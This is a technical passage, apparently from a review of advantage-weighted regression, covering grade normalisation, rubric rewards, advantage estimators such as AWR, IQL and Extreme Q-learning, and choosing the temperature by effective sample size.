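| Grades | Raw grades, β = 2.55 | Z-scores, β = 1 | Quantiles, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6, 10 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.356 | 0.647 | 0.560 |
| 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 | 0.260 | 0.647 | 0.560 |

In the last row, the best answer is graded a tenth of a point above the next two. Raw grades give the four answers nearly equal probability, but z-scores give the best one almost two thirds. This is useful if the grader detects real differences in quality but compresses them into a narrow range. If the answers are equally good, the policy is learning from rounding errors. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

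With only two answers, the z-scores don't reflect the size of the difference between the grades, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. They are always +1 and −1 unless the grades tie, so at β = 1 the better answer gets a share of 0.88 whether the grades are 1 and 10 or 5.0 and 5.1. If all the grades are equal, σ is zero and the z-score is undefined. It is usually set to zero, which gives all the answers the same weight.

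For pass/fail grades, σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is the fraction of answers that pass. It is largest when half of them pass and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of eight passes, dividing by σ makes the advantages almost three times as large. In groups of 64 to 128 with one pass, the factor is around ten. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by σ makes GRPO give more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. In large groups, a small improvement gets a weight of about 4.6 on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate, compared with 2 at 50%.

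These calculations are for GRPO, which weights answers in direct proportion to their advantages. Exponential weights amplify the effect. At β = 1, they multiply the odds of a passing answer relative to a failing one by exp(2), or 7.4, when half of the answers pass, and by exp(4.6), or about 98, when 5% pass. If a faulty test sometimes accepts wrong programs, those programs get the most weight on prompts where almost all other answers fail.

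Experimental evidence on dropping the division is limited. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with the division, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without it, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Such a short experiment with GRPO provides little evidence about exponential weights.

A gentler alternative is to divide all advantages by one number for the whole record. MARWIL does roughly this with a running estimate of the typical size of an advantage. This scaling makes β independent of the grader's units but preserves the differences between prompts, so answers to the same prompt with nearly equal grades still get nearly equal weights.

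### Quantiles

If only the order of the grades is trustworthy, replacing each grade with its quantile keeps that order and discards the distances between grades. In the running example, the quantiles are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At β = 0.25, each step up the ranking multiplies an answer's weight by e, or 2.72, and the shares are 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. Raising the top grade from 10 to 100 would not change these shares. The best answer's weight can be at most exp(1/β) times the worst answer's, which is 55 times at this β.

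The drawback is that quantiles treat a narrow win and a huge one the same. They also exaggerate trivial differences, as the table shows. Ties also need care. For example, if a test suite passes half of the answers, every passing answer has a quantile of 1 and every failing one has a quantile of 0.5.

Matrenok and colleagues use quantiles to solve the problem of the normaliser. Their method, QRPO, doesn't weight examples. It uses squared-error regression to fit the log-probabilities that π* would assign, with the fixed reference policy in the place of μ, and for this it needs the value of Z for each prompt. Estimating Z from sampled rewards is hopeless at low temperatures because a few rare, very high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. But if the rewards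 are continuous, their quantiles under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With continuous quantiles, Z and the mean are the same for every prompt. This helps AWR too, although its weights omit Z. Omitting Z no longer favours prompts whose grades are widely spread. Z-scores approximately remove this bias. For one prompt graded 3, 5, 6 and 10 and another graded 5, 6, 6 and 7, the average weights are 2.30 and 1.06 with raw grades at β = 2, but 1.70 and 1.59 with z-scores at β = 1.

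Quantiles also make β easier to interpret. Matrenok and colleagues note that β values are comparable across tasks whatever the original units. When β is small, the ideal policy resembles sampling 1/β + 1 answers from the reference policy and keeping the best, so β = 0.1 corresponds roughly to the best of eleven.

Estimating the quantiles requires other graded answers to the same prompt. QRPO generates between 1 and 20 of these from the reference policy. Generating more helped when the training answers came from the same policy. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three reference answers were enough, since most of the training answers beat them. With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so it only records which of the two answers got the higher grade.

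### Combining several criteria

Rubrics need a rule for turning several judgements into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets only the essential one scores 0.34, while an answer that misses it but meets the other three scores 0.66. A weighted sum always allows this kind of compensation, which is a problem when the essential criterion is, for example, the correct dose of a drug.

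The exponential turns the sum into a product, so each criterion the answer meets multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1 but makes each criterion count for less in a longer rubric. With equal weights and β = 0.1, meeting one more criterion multiplies the odds by 4.2 in a 7-item rubric and by 1.6 in a 20-item rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which gave better results overall than their weighted sum. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has grading rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge in training marked answers without help, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric that another model wrote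 without seeing a reference answer, and 35.9% when the rubric was based on a reference answer. The test favours the rubric-trained models because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and the same model served as judge in training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without these problems, the gain over unaided marks was smaller, at most 7% in relative terms.

Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score for a criterion is the log-odds of answering "yes" to whether an answer meets it. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, this gap averaged 22, but it varied across criteria with a standard deviation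 of about 9 because the judge was more decisive about some than others.

Making the gaps equal made the rankings worse. Even when the adjustment used the true labels, the proportion of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's score by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that score. Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They split all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one.

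The table compares this clipping with three simpler treatments. The first two columns give the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly in the PointRubric dataset. The last column gives a Mistral model's WritingBench score after GRPO training with the Qwen judge. The model scored 43.3 before training.

| Criterion score | Mistral judge | Qwen judge | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-odds | 75.3 | 84.9 | 45.8 |
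| Yes or no | 31.4 | 62.8 | – |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6 | 85.1 | 48.5 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 85.4 | 52.2 |

Yes-or-no scores do badly mainly because they produce many ties, which count as errors here. Clipping makes little difference to the stronger judge's rankings on this dataset, but it raised the figure from 37.0% to 42.1% on a harder one. The WritingBench gain over raw scores is much larger than the variation across three training runs.

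The order of adding criteria and computing z-scores also matters. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that adding criteria first gives a correct answer in the wrong format the same reward as a wrong answer in the right format. Computing z-scores for each criterion first gives them different rewards, but it favours criteria that almost every answer meets. Suppose two of four answers are correct and three have the right format. Being wrong then lowers an answer's score by 2 points, while bad formatting lowers it by 2.3. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore reduce a criterion's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. In mathematics training, this improved correctness over z-scores alone in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, but each result comes from a single training run.

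### Ratings compared with preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made the first direct comparison of ratings and preferences collected for the same answers. Annotators read a prompt and two answers, rated each answer on five-point scales, and then said which was better and by how much. Usually three to five people judged each pair. The strength of preference correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which shows that a five-point scale is too coarse to record some differences that people can see.

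They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, examples weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

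The benchmark has 2,985 comparisons, so sampling error is roughly half a point, and the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is within it. Recording how strong each preference was seems to matter more than the choice between ratings and preferences. Strict filtering had also removed pairs from the preference data if annotators disagreed widely or had no clear favourite on average.

More recently, Matrenok and colleagues compared ways of using the same numerical grades by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems graded by pass rate. Before training, the model passed 20.9% of the tests on average. QRPO, which uses each grade separately, raised this to 32.7%, and DPO, which uses only which of two programs did better, raised it to 30.2%. REBEL, which uses the size of the difference, reached only 26.1%. Since REBEL uses more of the information in the grades than DPO but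 scored lower, some of QRPO's lead probably comes from the training method rather than the extra information. In chat, where all the methods took their grades or preferences from one reward model, QRPO's win rate (adjusted for answer length) for Llama on one dataset was 49.8%, compared with 39.4% for DPO. For a Mistral model on the same dataset, both reached 38.8%.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why turning grades into differences can help or hurt. Suppose a grade is the sum of the answer's quality and a disturbance that affects every answer to the prompt equally, such as the difficulty of the question. Taking differences between answers to the same prompt cancels the disturbance, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. It also discards information, which is a problem if a prompt's answers are mostly alike and the useful contrasts are between prompts.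 In simulations, fitting the grades directly worked better when there was no disturbance, but fitting differences worked better once the disturbance was large enough.

Another test compared both methods on 1,000 real prompts, with answers from a small Llama model and grades from three existing reward models. Each method trained a simple scoring function to pick the best answer to new prompts. With 64 or more graded answers per training prompt, fitting differences lost significantly less reward under all three graders, and with 512 the loss was 10% to 24% smaller. Few records contain that many answers to the same prompt.

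## Estimating the advantage

Once the grades are on one scale, the next step is to estimate each action's advantage, although the data usually include only one action and one outcome for each state. Some estimators use the observed outcome in place of Q, and others use a critic's prediction. They also differ in whose behaviour they use as the baseline, which determines whether the derivation of the exponential weights still applies.

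### Observed returns

MARWIL and AWR both subtract a fitted V from the return that followed the action:

A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … − V(s_t)

Estimating the advantage as the observed return minus V requires complete runs. If V is accurate, the estimate is unbiased for the behaviour policy μ, because the rest of the run is a fair sample of what μ does next. But its variance is high, because chance events at every later step affect the return. If an operator grips a shirt's collar well and drops the shirt ten seconds later, the grip gets a low return. A graded answer has no later steps, so any noise comes from the grading.

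A k-step return keeps the first k rewards and replaces the rest with V:

A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

Replacing the rewards after step k with the discounted value estimate γ^k V(s_{t+k}) removes the randomness of those rewards, but errors in V now enter the advantage estimate twice. If e(s) is V's error in state s, the estimate is off by γ^k e(s_{t+k}) − e(s_t).

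TD(λ) takes a weighted average of returns of all lengths. The k-step return has a weight of (1−λ)λ^(k−1). At λ = 0.95, the one-step return gets 5% of the weight and the average length is 20 steps. AWR uses TD(λ), although plain returns did only somewhat worse in the 2019 tests.

Longer returns can hurt performance when older policies produced the data. Wang, Novikov and colleagues found that five-step returns lowered the scores of their method, critic regularised regression (CRR). They explain that the recorded rewards reflect the old policies' choices, while CRR needs the advantage under the policy in training. This objection applies less to AWR, because its derivation uses the behaviour policy's advantage.

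### A critic's estimate minus a baseline

CRR replaces the observed return with a learned Q, which averages over the luck of many similar runs. Its baseline is the average Q of m actions sampled from the policy in training:

A_mean(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (1/m) Σ_j Q(s,a_j)

Estimating the advantage from a learned Q requires no complete runs and no separate V, but any error in Q carries over into the estimate. For graded answers, a reward model that predicts grades can serve as Q. It smooths out the grader's random errors but introduces prediction errors of its own.

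With few samples, the baseline is noisy. CRR uses m = 4, and if all four sampled actions are poor, a mediocre recorded action looks good. In the running example, the grades are 3, 5, 6 and 10, so a₂ is one point below average. If the four answers are equally likely and the grades serve as Q, the mean of four samples falls below 5 in 53 of 256 cases (21%). In those cases, a₂ has a positive estimated advantage, and a filter that keeps everything above zero would keep it. Sixteen samples would reduce this to about 5%.

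Errors in the baseline average out to zero, but they still make exponential weights too large on average. A baseline that is too low raises the weights more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers them. At β = 2, estimating the baseline from four samples inflates the example's weights by an average of 21%. The error multiplies all four answers' weights by the same factor, so it gives the prompt too much influence without favouring its worse answers.

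A pessimistic alternative is to subtract the highest Q among the samples:

A_max(s,a) = Q(s,a) − max_j Q(s,a_j)

With the maximum as the baseline, a₂ has a positive advantage only if all four samples are a₁, which happens 0.4% of the time. The estimate is biased downwards, and the bias grows with m. Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested both baselines with a filter. The maximum did better on simple tasks, raising the score from 755 to 833 for turning an object with a finger and from 881 to 929 for standing. It lowered the score from 412 to 226 for a running humanoid. On that task, the filter kept 10–12% of the recorded actions with the mean but only 2–5% with the maximum, which was probably too few to learn from. These scores come from the best snapshot of each training run, and finding that snapshot requires running the policy.

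### Several answers to the same prompt

If n graded answers share a prompt, their mean can serve as the baseline, with no critic at all:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n

The mean includes the answer's own grade, which pulls the estimate towards zero. In a group of n answers, the estimated advantage is (n−1)/n times the difference between the answer's grade and the average of the *other* grades. In the running example, leaving each answer's own grade out of its baseline changes the advantages from −3, −1, 0 and +4 to −4, −1.33, 0 and +5.33. If all groups are the same size, the shrinkage has the same effect as a higher temperature. In a record with mixed group sizes, it flattens the weights more for small groups. In a group of two, it halves the difference between the two grades, and a single answer always gets an advantage of zero.

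The group mean is also a noisy estimate of the usual score. In the running example, its standard error is about 1.5 points. At β = 2, an error of that size multiplies or divides all four weights by 2.1, which again changes only how much influence the prompt has. The baseline reflects whatever mixture of models produced the group.

### Training a critic on recorded actions

The standard way to train Q on recorded multi-step runs is to fit Q(s,a) to a target that combines the reward and the value of the next state. Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s',a'), with the maximum taken over all actions a'. The maximum often falls on an unrecorded action whose value is overestimated, and training then carries the error into the estimates for earlier states. CRR instead samples a' from the policy being trained, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

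SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the next action in the record:

minimise the average of (r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a))²

Here a' is the recorded next action, so the critic never has to score an unrecorded one. With enough data, the fit gives the behaviour policy's Q. But this Q is the expected return if the operators go on acting as they did in the record, so an excellent move gets a low value if they usually followed it with poor ones.

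Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, changed the SARSA loss to estimate the value of the better recorded actions. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), alternates between two fits:

```
fit V:  minimise the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,  with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)
fit Q:  minimise the average of (r + γ V(s') − Q(s,a))²
```

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.7, a squared error therefore counts 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below, which pushes V up. The V that minimises this loss is the τ-*expectile* of the recorded actions' Q values. For values of 3, 5, 6 and 10 and τ = 0.7, the expectile is 7, because the pulls in the two directions balance there:

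0.7 × (10 − 7) = 0.3 × [(7 − 3) + (7 − 5) + (7 − 6)] = 2.1

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, 6, and the method is SARSA. The expectile rises to 8.67 at τ = 0.9 and 9.84 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best behaviour that uses only recorded actions.

Fitting Q separately keeps the critic from overvaluing actions that succeed by luck. Suppose a grip works one time in ten. Applying a 0.9-expectile directly to its outcomes, nine 0s and a 1, would give the grip a value of 0.5. IQL instead fits Q with ordinary squared error, which gives 0.1, and then applies the expectile across different actions rather than across lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same action.

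After training the critic, IQL extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression, using the smaller of two Q estimates minus V as the advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this procedure, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) computes advantages the same way, typically with the expectile τ set to 0.7. Raising τ increases V and, through the targets, Q, so the conservatism that the latter attributes to a high expectile comes instead from taking the smaller Q estimate.

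Extreme Q-learning replaces the expectile loss with one that matches the exponential weights. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, fit V by minimising the average of

exp(u/β) − u/β − 1, with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives the condition that exp(u/β) must average 1 over the recorded actions. But exp(u/β) is the advantage weight, so this V makes the weights in each state average 1 and the missing normaliser Z(s) is no longer a problem. Solving for V gives

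V(s) = β log Σ_a μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

In the running example at β = 2, V is 7.67, and the weights are the same as those from dividing each weight by the prompt's average weight. With this V, the prompt with grades of 5, 6, 6 and 7 has the same influence as the running example. Subtracting the mean instead gives the running example 2.2 times the influence of that prompt, and subtracting a 0.7-expectile gives it 1.5 times.

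This fit is called *Gumbel regression* after the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. Garg and colleagues argue that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates gives a critic's errors this skewed distribution, whereas squared error assumes a symmetric one. The errors they measured while training a standard critic fit the Gumbel distribution better than the normal distribution.

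The Extreme Q-learning paper acknowledges that its loss is hard to minimise in practice. At β = 1, a Q that is 10 above V contributes about 22,000 to the loss, compared with 70 under an expectile loss with τ = 0.7. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this with a polynomial approximation to the exponential. Keeping only the squared term would reduce the fit to an ordinary mean, so the approximation has to balance stability against emphasis on high values.

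### Whose advantage it is

AWR's derivation starts from an identity that expresses a policy's improvement over μ in terms of μ's own advantages. The proof that π* is at least as good as μ relies on the same identity, so it applies when the advantages are estimated from observed returns or with a SARSA critic, but not with other critics. With another critic, the formula for π* still gives a policy close to μ, but that policy gives more weight to actions that would be valuable if a different policy chose the later actions.

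CRR's critic estimates the advantage under the policy being trained. Wang, Novikov and colleagues prove that each round improves on the previous policy, assuming an exact critic, finitely many states and a limit on divergence in every state.

The policy that IQL trains with its advantage weights is different from the one its critic evaluates, and may be worse. The critic's V is an expectile of Q over μ's actions, meaning a weighted average in which values above V get weight τ and values below it get weight 1 − τ. V is therefore the value of a policy that, in every state, multiplies μ's odds of taking an above-V action by τ/(1 − τ), or 2.33 at τ = 0.7.

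For example, suppose a robot can fold a shirt in two ways. The plain fold works half the time. The quick fold works if and only if one particular grip follows it. Operators chose the two folds equally often and used the right grip after only 1% of quick folds, so they succeeded in 25.5% of attempts. The table gives the success rate of the exact reweighted policy, which has a separate set of action probabilities for each state.

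| Critic | Value of the quick fold | Success at β = 1 | Success at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy (SARSA) | 0.01 | 32% | 50% |
| Best recorded actions (IQL as τ → 1) | 1 | 21% | 99% |
| Extreme Q-learning | 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 | 32% | 80% |

An optimistic critic, such as the one for the best recorded actions, needs a low temperature. This critic rates the quick fold above the plain fold because it calculates its value as if the right grip will follow. At β = 1, the weights are so flat that they raise the probability of that grip only from 1% to 2.7%, and the resulting policy does worse than the recorded behavior. At β = 0.1, the weights are sharp enough to make the grip likely, and the policy succeeds nearly twice as often as one trained with the SARSA critic, which still rates the plain fold higher.

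IQL's optimism depends on how often the good action occurs. With τ = 0.9, it gives the quick fold a value of only 0.08, and τ would have to exceed 0.99 to give the quick fold a higher value than the plain one.

The values in Extreme Q-learning include a penalty of β times the policy's divergence from μ at every future step, so the critic accounts for how far the final policy can move. The exact solution maximises return minus this penalty. Since μ has no penalty, the solution's return can't be lower than μ's.

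These distinctions disappear for single graded answers because nothing follows the answer, so all the critics estimate the same Q. They differ only in the baseline, which affects how much influence each prompt gets.

### How the critics compare in practice

D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets, scores policies on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The table adds up the scores for nine locomotion datasets, six datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, and three datasets of kitchen tasks. The first three rows come from Kostrikov and colleagues and the last two from Garg and colleagues. The one-step method trains a critic for the behaviour policy and then uses exponential weights, so it is close to IQL with τ = 0.5.

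| Method | Locomotion | Mazes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 467 | 100 | 155 |
| One-step method | 685 | 125 | – |
| IQL | 692 | 378 | 160 |
| Extreme Q-learning, same settings within each group | 725 | 386 | 201 |
| Extreme Q-learning, tuned for each dataset | 753 | 421 | 219 |

On locomotion, the behaviour policy's critic does almost as well as IQL because the data contains many nearly optimal runs. The mazes require *stitching*, or joining the start of one run to the end of another. In the two largest mazes, the one-step method scored 0 on both, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. The one-step results use different network and batch sizes from IQL's, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

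Kostrikov and colleagues also built a small maze and used data from one optimal run and 99 random ones. The one-step critic's values fell quickly with distance from the goal, while IQL's values with τ = 0.95 closely matched the optimal ones.

Extreme Q-learning's lead over IQL is small on the maze tasks and larger on the kitchen tasks. Its tuned results call for caution because choosing settings for each dataset requires test runs, which are impossible when learning only from a fixed dataset. IQL is also sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

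Newer comparisons are narrower. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) replaces Gumbel regression with quantile regression and compares the training stability of this approach with that of the Maclaurin method. It concludes that two additions, a regulariser on the values and a deliberately low estimate, are essential, but the ablation covers only one dataset, for a one-legged hopping robot.

*QPILOTS* (2026), which uses a critic to steer a large pre-trained robot policy, compared four ways of training that critic on one manipulation task. SARSA did best, with a 90% success rate after 500,000 training steps. Critics trained on observed returns learned more slowly at first because large negative rewards dominated the early returns. IQL and a Q-learning variant gave erratic results. The comparison shows that a more ambitious critic doesn't always perform better, but it is weak evidence about which critic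 is best for a fixed record, because the robot kept collecting data during training and the mix of recorded actions kept changing.

How the policy uses the critic can also change the comparison. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a system picks the best of several candidate actions, only the critic's ranking of them matters. AWR's exponential weights also depend on the gaps between the critic's values. If a critic ranks actions perfectly but doubles every gap, it works as well as an accurate one for picking the best action, but in AWR it has the same effect as halving β.

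*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) shows how large this effect can be. With an IQL critic on a simulated running task, AWR scored 71, while a method that moves the policy's actions towards higher Q values, with a penalty for leaving the data, scored 101. A low AWR score therefore does not show that the critic is bad.

### When every state appears only once

V(s) is meant to estimate the average return from state s. If each state appears only once in the data, the only estimate of that average is its single return. A flexible enough network can then minimise the squared error (R − V(s))² by setting V(s) = R for every example. All the advantages become zero, all the weights become 1, and AWR becomes plain imitation. The same thing happens when the baseline is a group mean and each group has only one answer.

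Most robot logs are like this, and so are user logs with long prompts. AWR works on such data only because V gives similar predictions for similar states, so the advantage still reflects how a return differs from the returns of similar states. The more closely V fits individual examples, the less the advantage reflects this difference.

In *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) found a related failure in the policy network when each state in the data has exactly one recorded action. AWR maximises the sum of w · log π(a|s), where every weight w is positive. For discrete actions, log π(a|s) is at most zero and reaches zero when π(a|s) = 1. A network that can memorise the data therefore maximises the sum by giving every recorded action a probability of 1, however small its weight. For continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the mean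 moves to the recorded action and the spread shrinks to the smallest value allowed.

This happens even if the advantages are exactly right, so a better V doesn't prevent it. Weights can only shift probability between different actions recorded in the same state, and here no state has two different recorded actions. The theorems assume a network large enough, and trained for long enough, to memorise the data, and they don't cover how the policy acts in new states.

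Kozakowski and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game called BitFlip. The player sees N bits and flips one at each of five steps, earning +1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and −1 for the reverse. The strategy is obvious, and the best total is 5, but when N is large almost no state recurs. After ten rounds of 1,000 moves, AWR's results were already getting worse as N reached 8, which gives 1,280 possible states. For N between 20 and 30, it struggled to gain even one point. Their method, QWR, still did well at N = 30, with about five billion states.

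QWR trains a Q critic and samples several actions in each recorded state. It computes each action's advantage as its Q-value minus the mean Q-value of the samples, then fits the policy to all the sampled actions, so every state has competing actions. The next table compares the median scores of QWR and AWR over five runs on simulated control tasks, after 100,000 and 1 million steps of experience.

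| Task | AWR, 100,000 | QWR, 100,000 | AWR, 1 million | QWR, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.4 | 2,323 | 2,506 | 4,511 |
| Walker | 67 | 1,301 | 1,668 | 4,558 |
| Hopper | 110 | 1,758 | 1,533 | 3,359 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 511 | 639 | 5,675 |

The gaps are large, but QWR changes both the critic and the number of actions per state, so we can't tell from the results which change matters more. QWR also samples from the policy that collected each state, which it stores for this purpose, but someone with an old log usually has no such policy. For their tests on fixed data, Kozakowski and colleagues instead sampled around each recorded action with a standard deviation of 0.4, and QWR matched or beat AWR. Sampling this way makes QWR depend on Q for actions nobody tried, which SARSA and IQL are designed to avoid.

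Neither failure raises an error, and both give a low training loss. The clearest sign of an overfitted V is that the advantages vary much less on the training data than on held-out runs. If their standard deviation is 0.1 on the training data and 2 on held-out runs, V has memorised its returns. Weights that are all close to 1 are a weaker sign, because a high temperature also produces them. If the policy network gives probabilities close to 1 to recorded actions with low weights as well as high ones, the weights are having no effect on those states. Comparing the policy's behaviour with that of an unweighted clone trained on the same data catches both problems.

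Holding out data can also correct the advantages. One can fit V on four fifths of the data, compute advantages on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth, so that every example's advantage comes from a V that was not fitted to that example's return. The policy network can still memorise the actions, which needs a separate remedy, such as stopping training early or collecting several graded answers per prompt.

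## Turning advantages into weights

A weight function uses each recorded action's estimated advantage, A, to set how much the action counts in training. The derivation gives exp(A/β), but its effect depends heavily on the size of the advantages, so many practitioners cap it, rescale it or replace it with a cut-off.

### Five weight functions

The plain exponential needs advantages on a known and stable scale, since doubling every advantage has the same effect as halving β. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *AWLS*, which presents a method for improving pretrained robot policies. If every task uses the same β, the weights are nearly equal on a task with small advantages, while on a task with large ones a single example can take almost all the weight in a batch.

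A clipped exponential, min(exp(A/β), c), depends on the scale in the same way until it reaches the cap c. All actions whose exponential exceeds the cap get the same weight, c.

A softmax over a minibatch, the small sample of the record that one training step uses, divides each exponential weight by the sum of the weights in that sample. Adding the same constant to every advantage leaves the normalized weights unchanged, but multiplying every advantage by a constant can change them.

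A binary filter gives actions with a positive advantage a weight of 1 and drops the rest. The weights depend on the zero point, and therefore on the baseline, but not on the scale of the advantages.

Keeping only a top fraction of the examples, such as the 10% with the highest advantages, uses the order of the advantages but not their size. It assumes that about that fraction of the record is worth imitating. If one cut-off is used for the whole record, it also assumes that advantages in different states are comparable.

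The table shows a₄'s share of the total weight in the running example, where the advantages are −3, −1, 0 and +4. The last two columns show this share if all the advantages double and if the baseline is 2 points too low, which makes every advantage 2 points too high.

| Weight function | Original advantages | Doubled | Baseline 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
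| Exponential clipped at 20, β = 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Softmax over the four answers, β = 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Binary, A > 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Top half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the low baseline, a₂ and a₃ also pass the binary filter, so a₄'s share falls to a third. The exponential shares stay the same, but the weights all grow, which gives the prompt more influence. Taking a softmax over the prompt's own answers prevents this.

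The binary filter is also sensitive to small errors in advantages near zero. In the original example, a₃ has an advantage of exactly 0, so keeping A ≥ 0 instead of A > 0 would halve a₄'s share. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, found that estimated advantages cluster around zero and that randomness in the estimates is enough to change the sign of many of them.

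### Choosing β with the effective sample size

The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is n when n examples have equal weights, and it approaches 1 as a single weight dominates. For a filter, it is the number of examples kept. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses it to describe how many examples a weighted regression meaningfully includes, since those with weights near zero barely affect the fit.

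In the running example at β = 2, the weights add up to 9.22 and their squares to 56.0, so the effective sample size is 9.22²/56.0 = 1.52 out of 4. It is 1.05 at β = 1 and 2.68 at β = 4.

For a large record, a formula gives the result directly if the advantages are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The exponential of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has an average of exp(v/2). The exponent in w = exp(A/β) has variance s²/β², and the exponent in w² = exp(2A/β) has variance 4s²/β². Therefore

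```
E[w]          = exp(s²/(2β²))
E[w²]         = exp(2s²/β²)
E[w]² / E[w²] = exp(s²/β² − 2s²/β²) = exp(−s²/β²)
```

As the record grows, ESS/n approaches this ratio because the averages of w and w² approach their expected values. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves the same limit for survey weights. The effective fraction of the record is 0.78 when s/β is 0.5, 0.37 when it is 1, and 0.018 when it is 2. Halving β from s to s/2 shrinks the effective fraction by a factor of 20.

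The formula can be badly wrong for small records. In the running example, s is 2.55, so the formula predicts 2.66 at β = 4, close to the true 2.68. At β = 2 it predicts 0.79, which is impossible because the effective sample size is never below 1. When s/β is 2, the examples that dominate the sum of squares lie about four standard deviations above the mean, and only about one example in 32,000 is that high. A record of a few thousand examples usually contains none of them, so its effective fraction is higher than the 0.018 the formula predicts.

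Solving the formula for β gives the temperature for a target fraction f:

β = s / √(log(1/f))

This gives β = 1.20s for an effective fraction of one half, 0.91s for 30% and 0.66s for 10%. Real advantages are rarely normal, so it is safer to compute the effective sample size from the actual weights and search for the β that hits the target. Bisection works because the effective sample size always rises with β. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) does this with astronomical data, flattening its weights until the effective sample size is 30% of the test set. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) uses a minimum effective sample size to set each temperature step in a statistical sampling method.

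Pass/fail grades need no search. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) uses softmax weights over a group of answers and sets the temperature from a target effective sample size. If k of n answers pass, m = n − k fail and the target is ν, then

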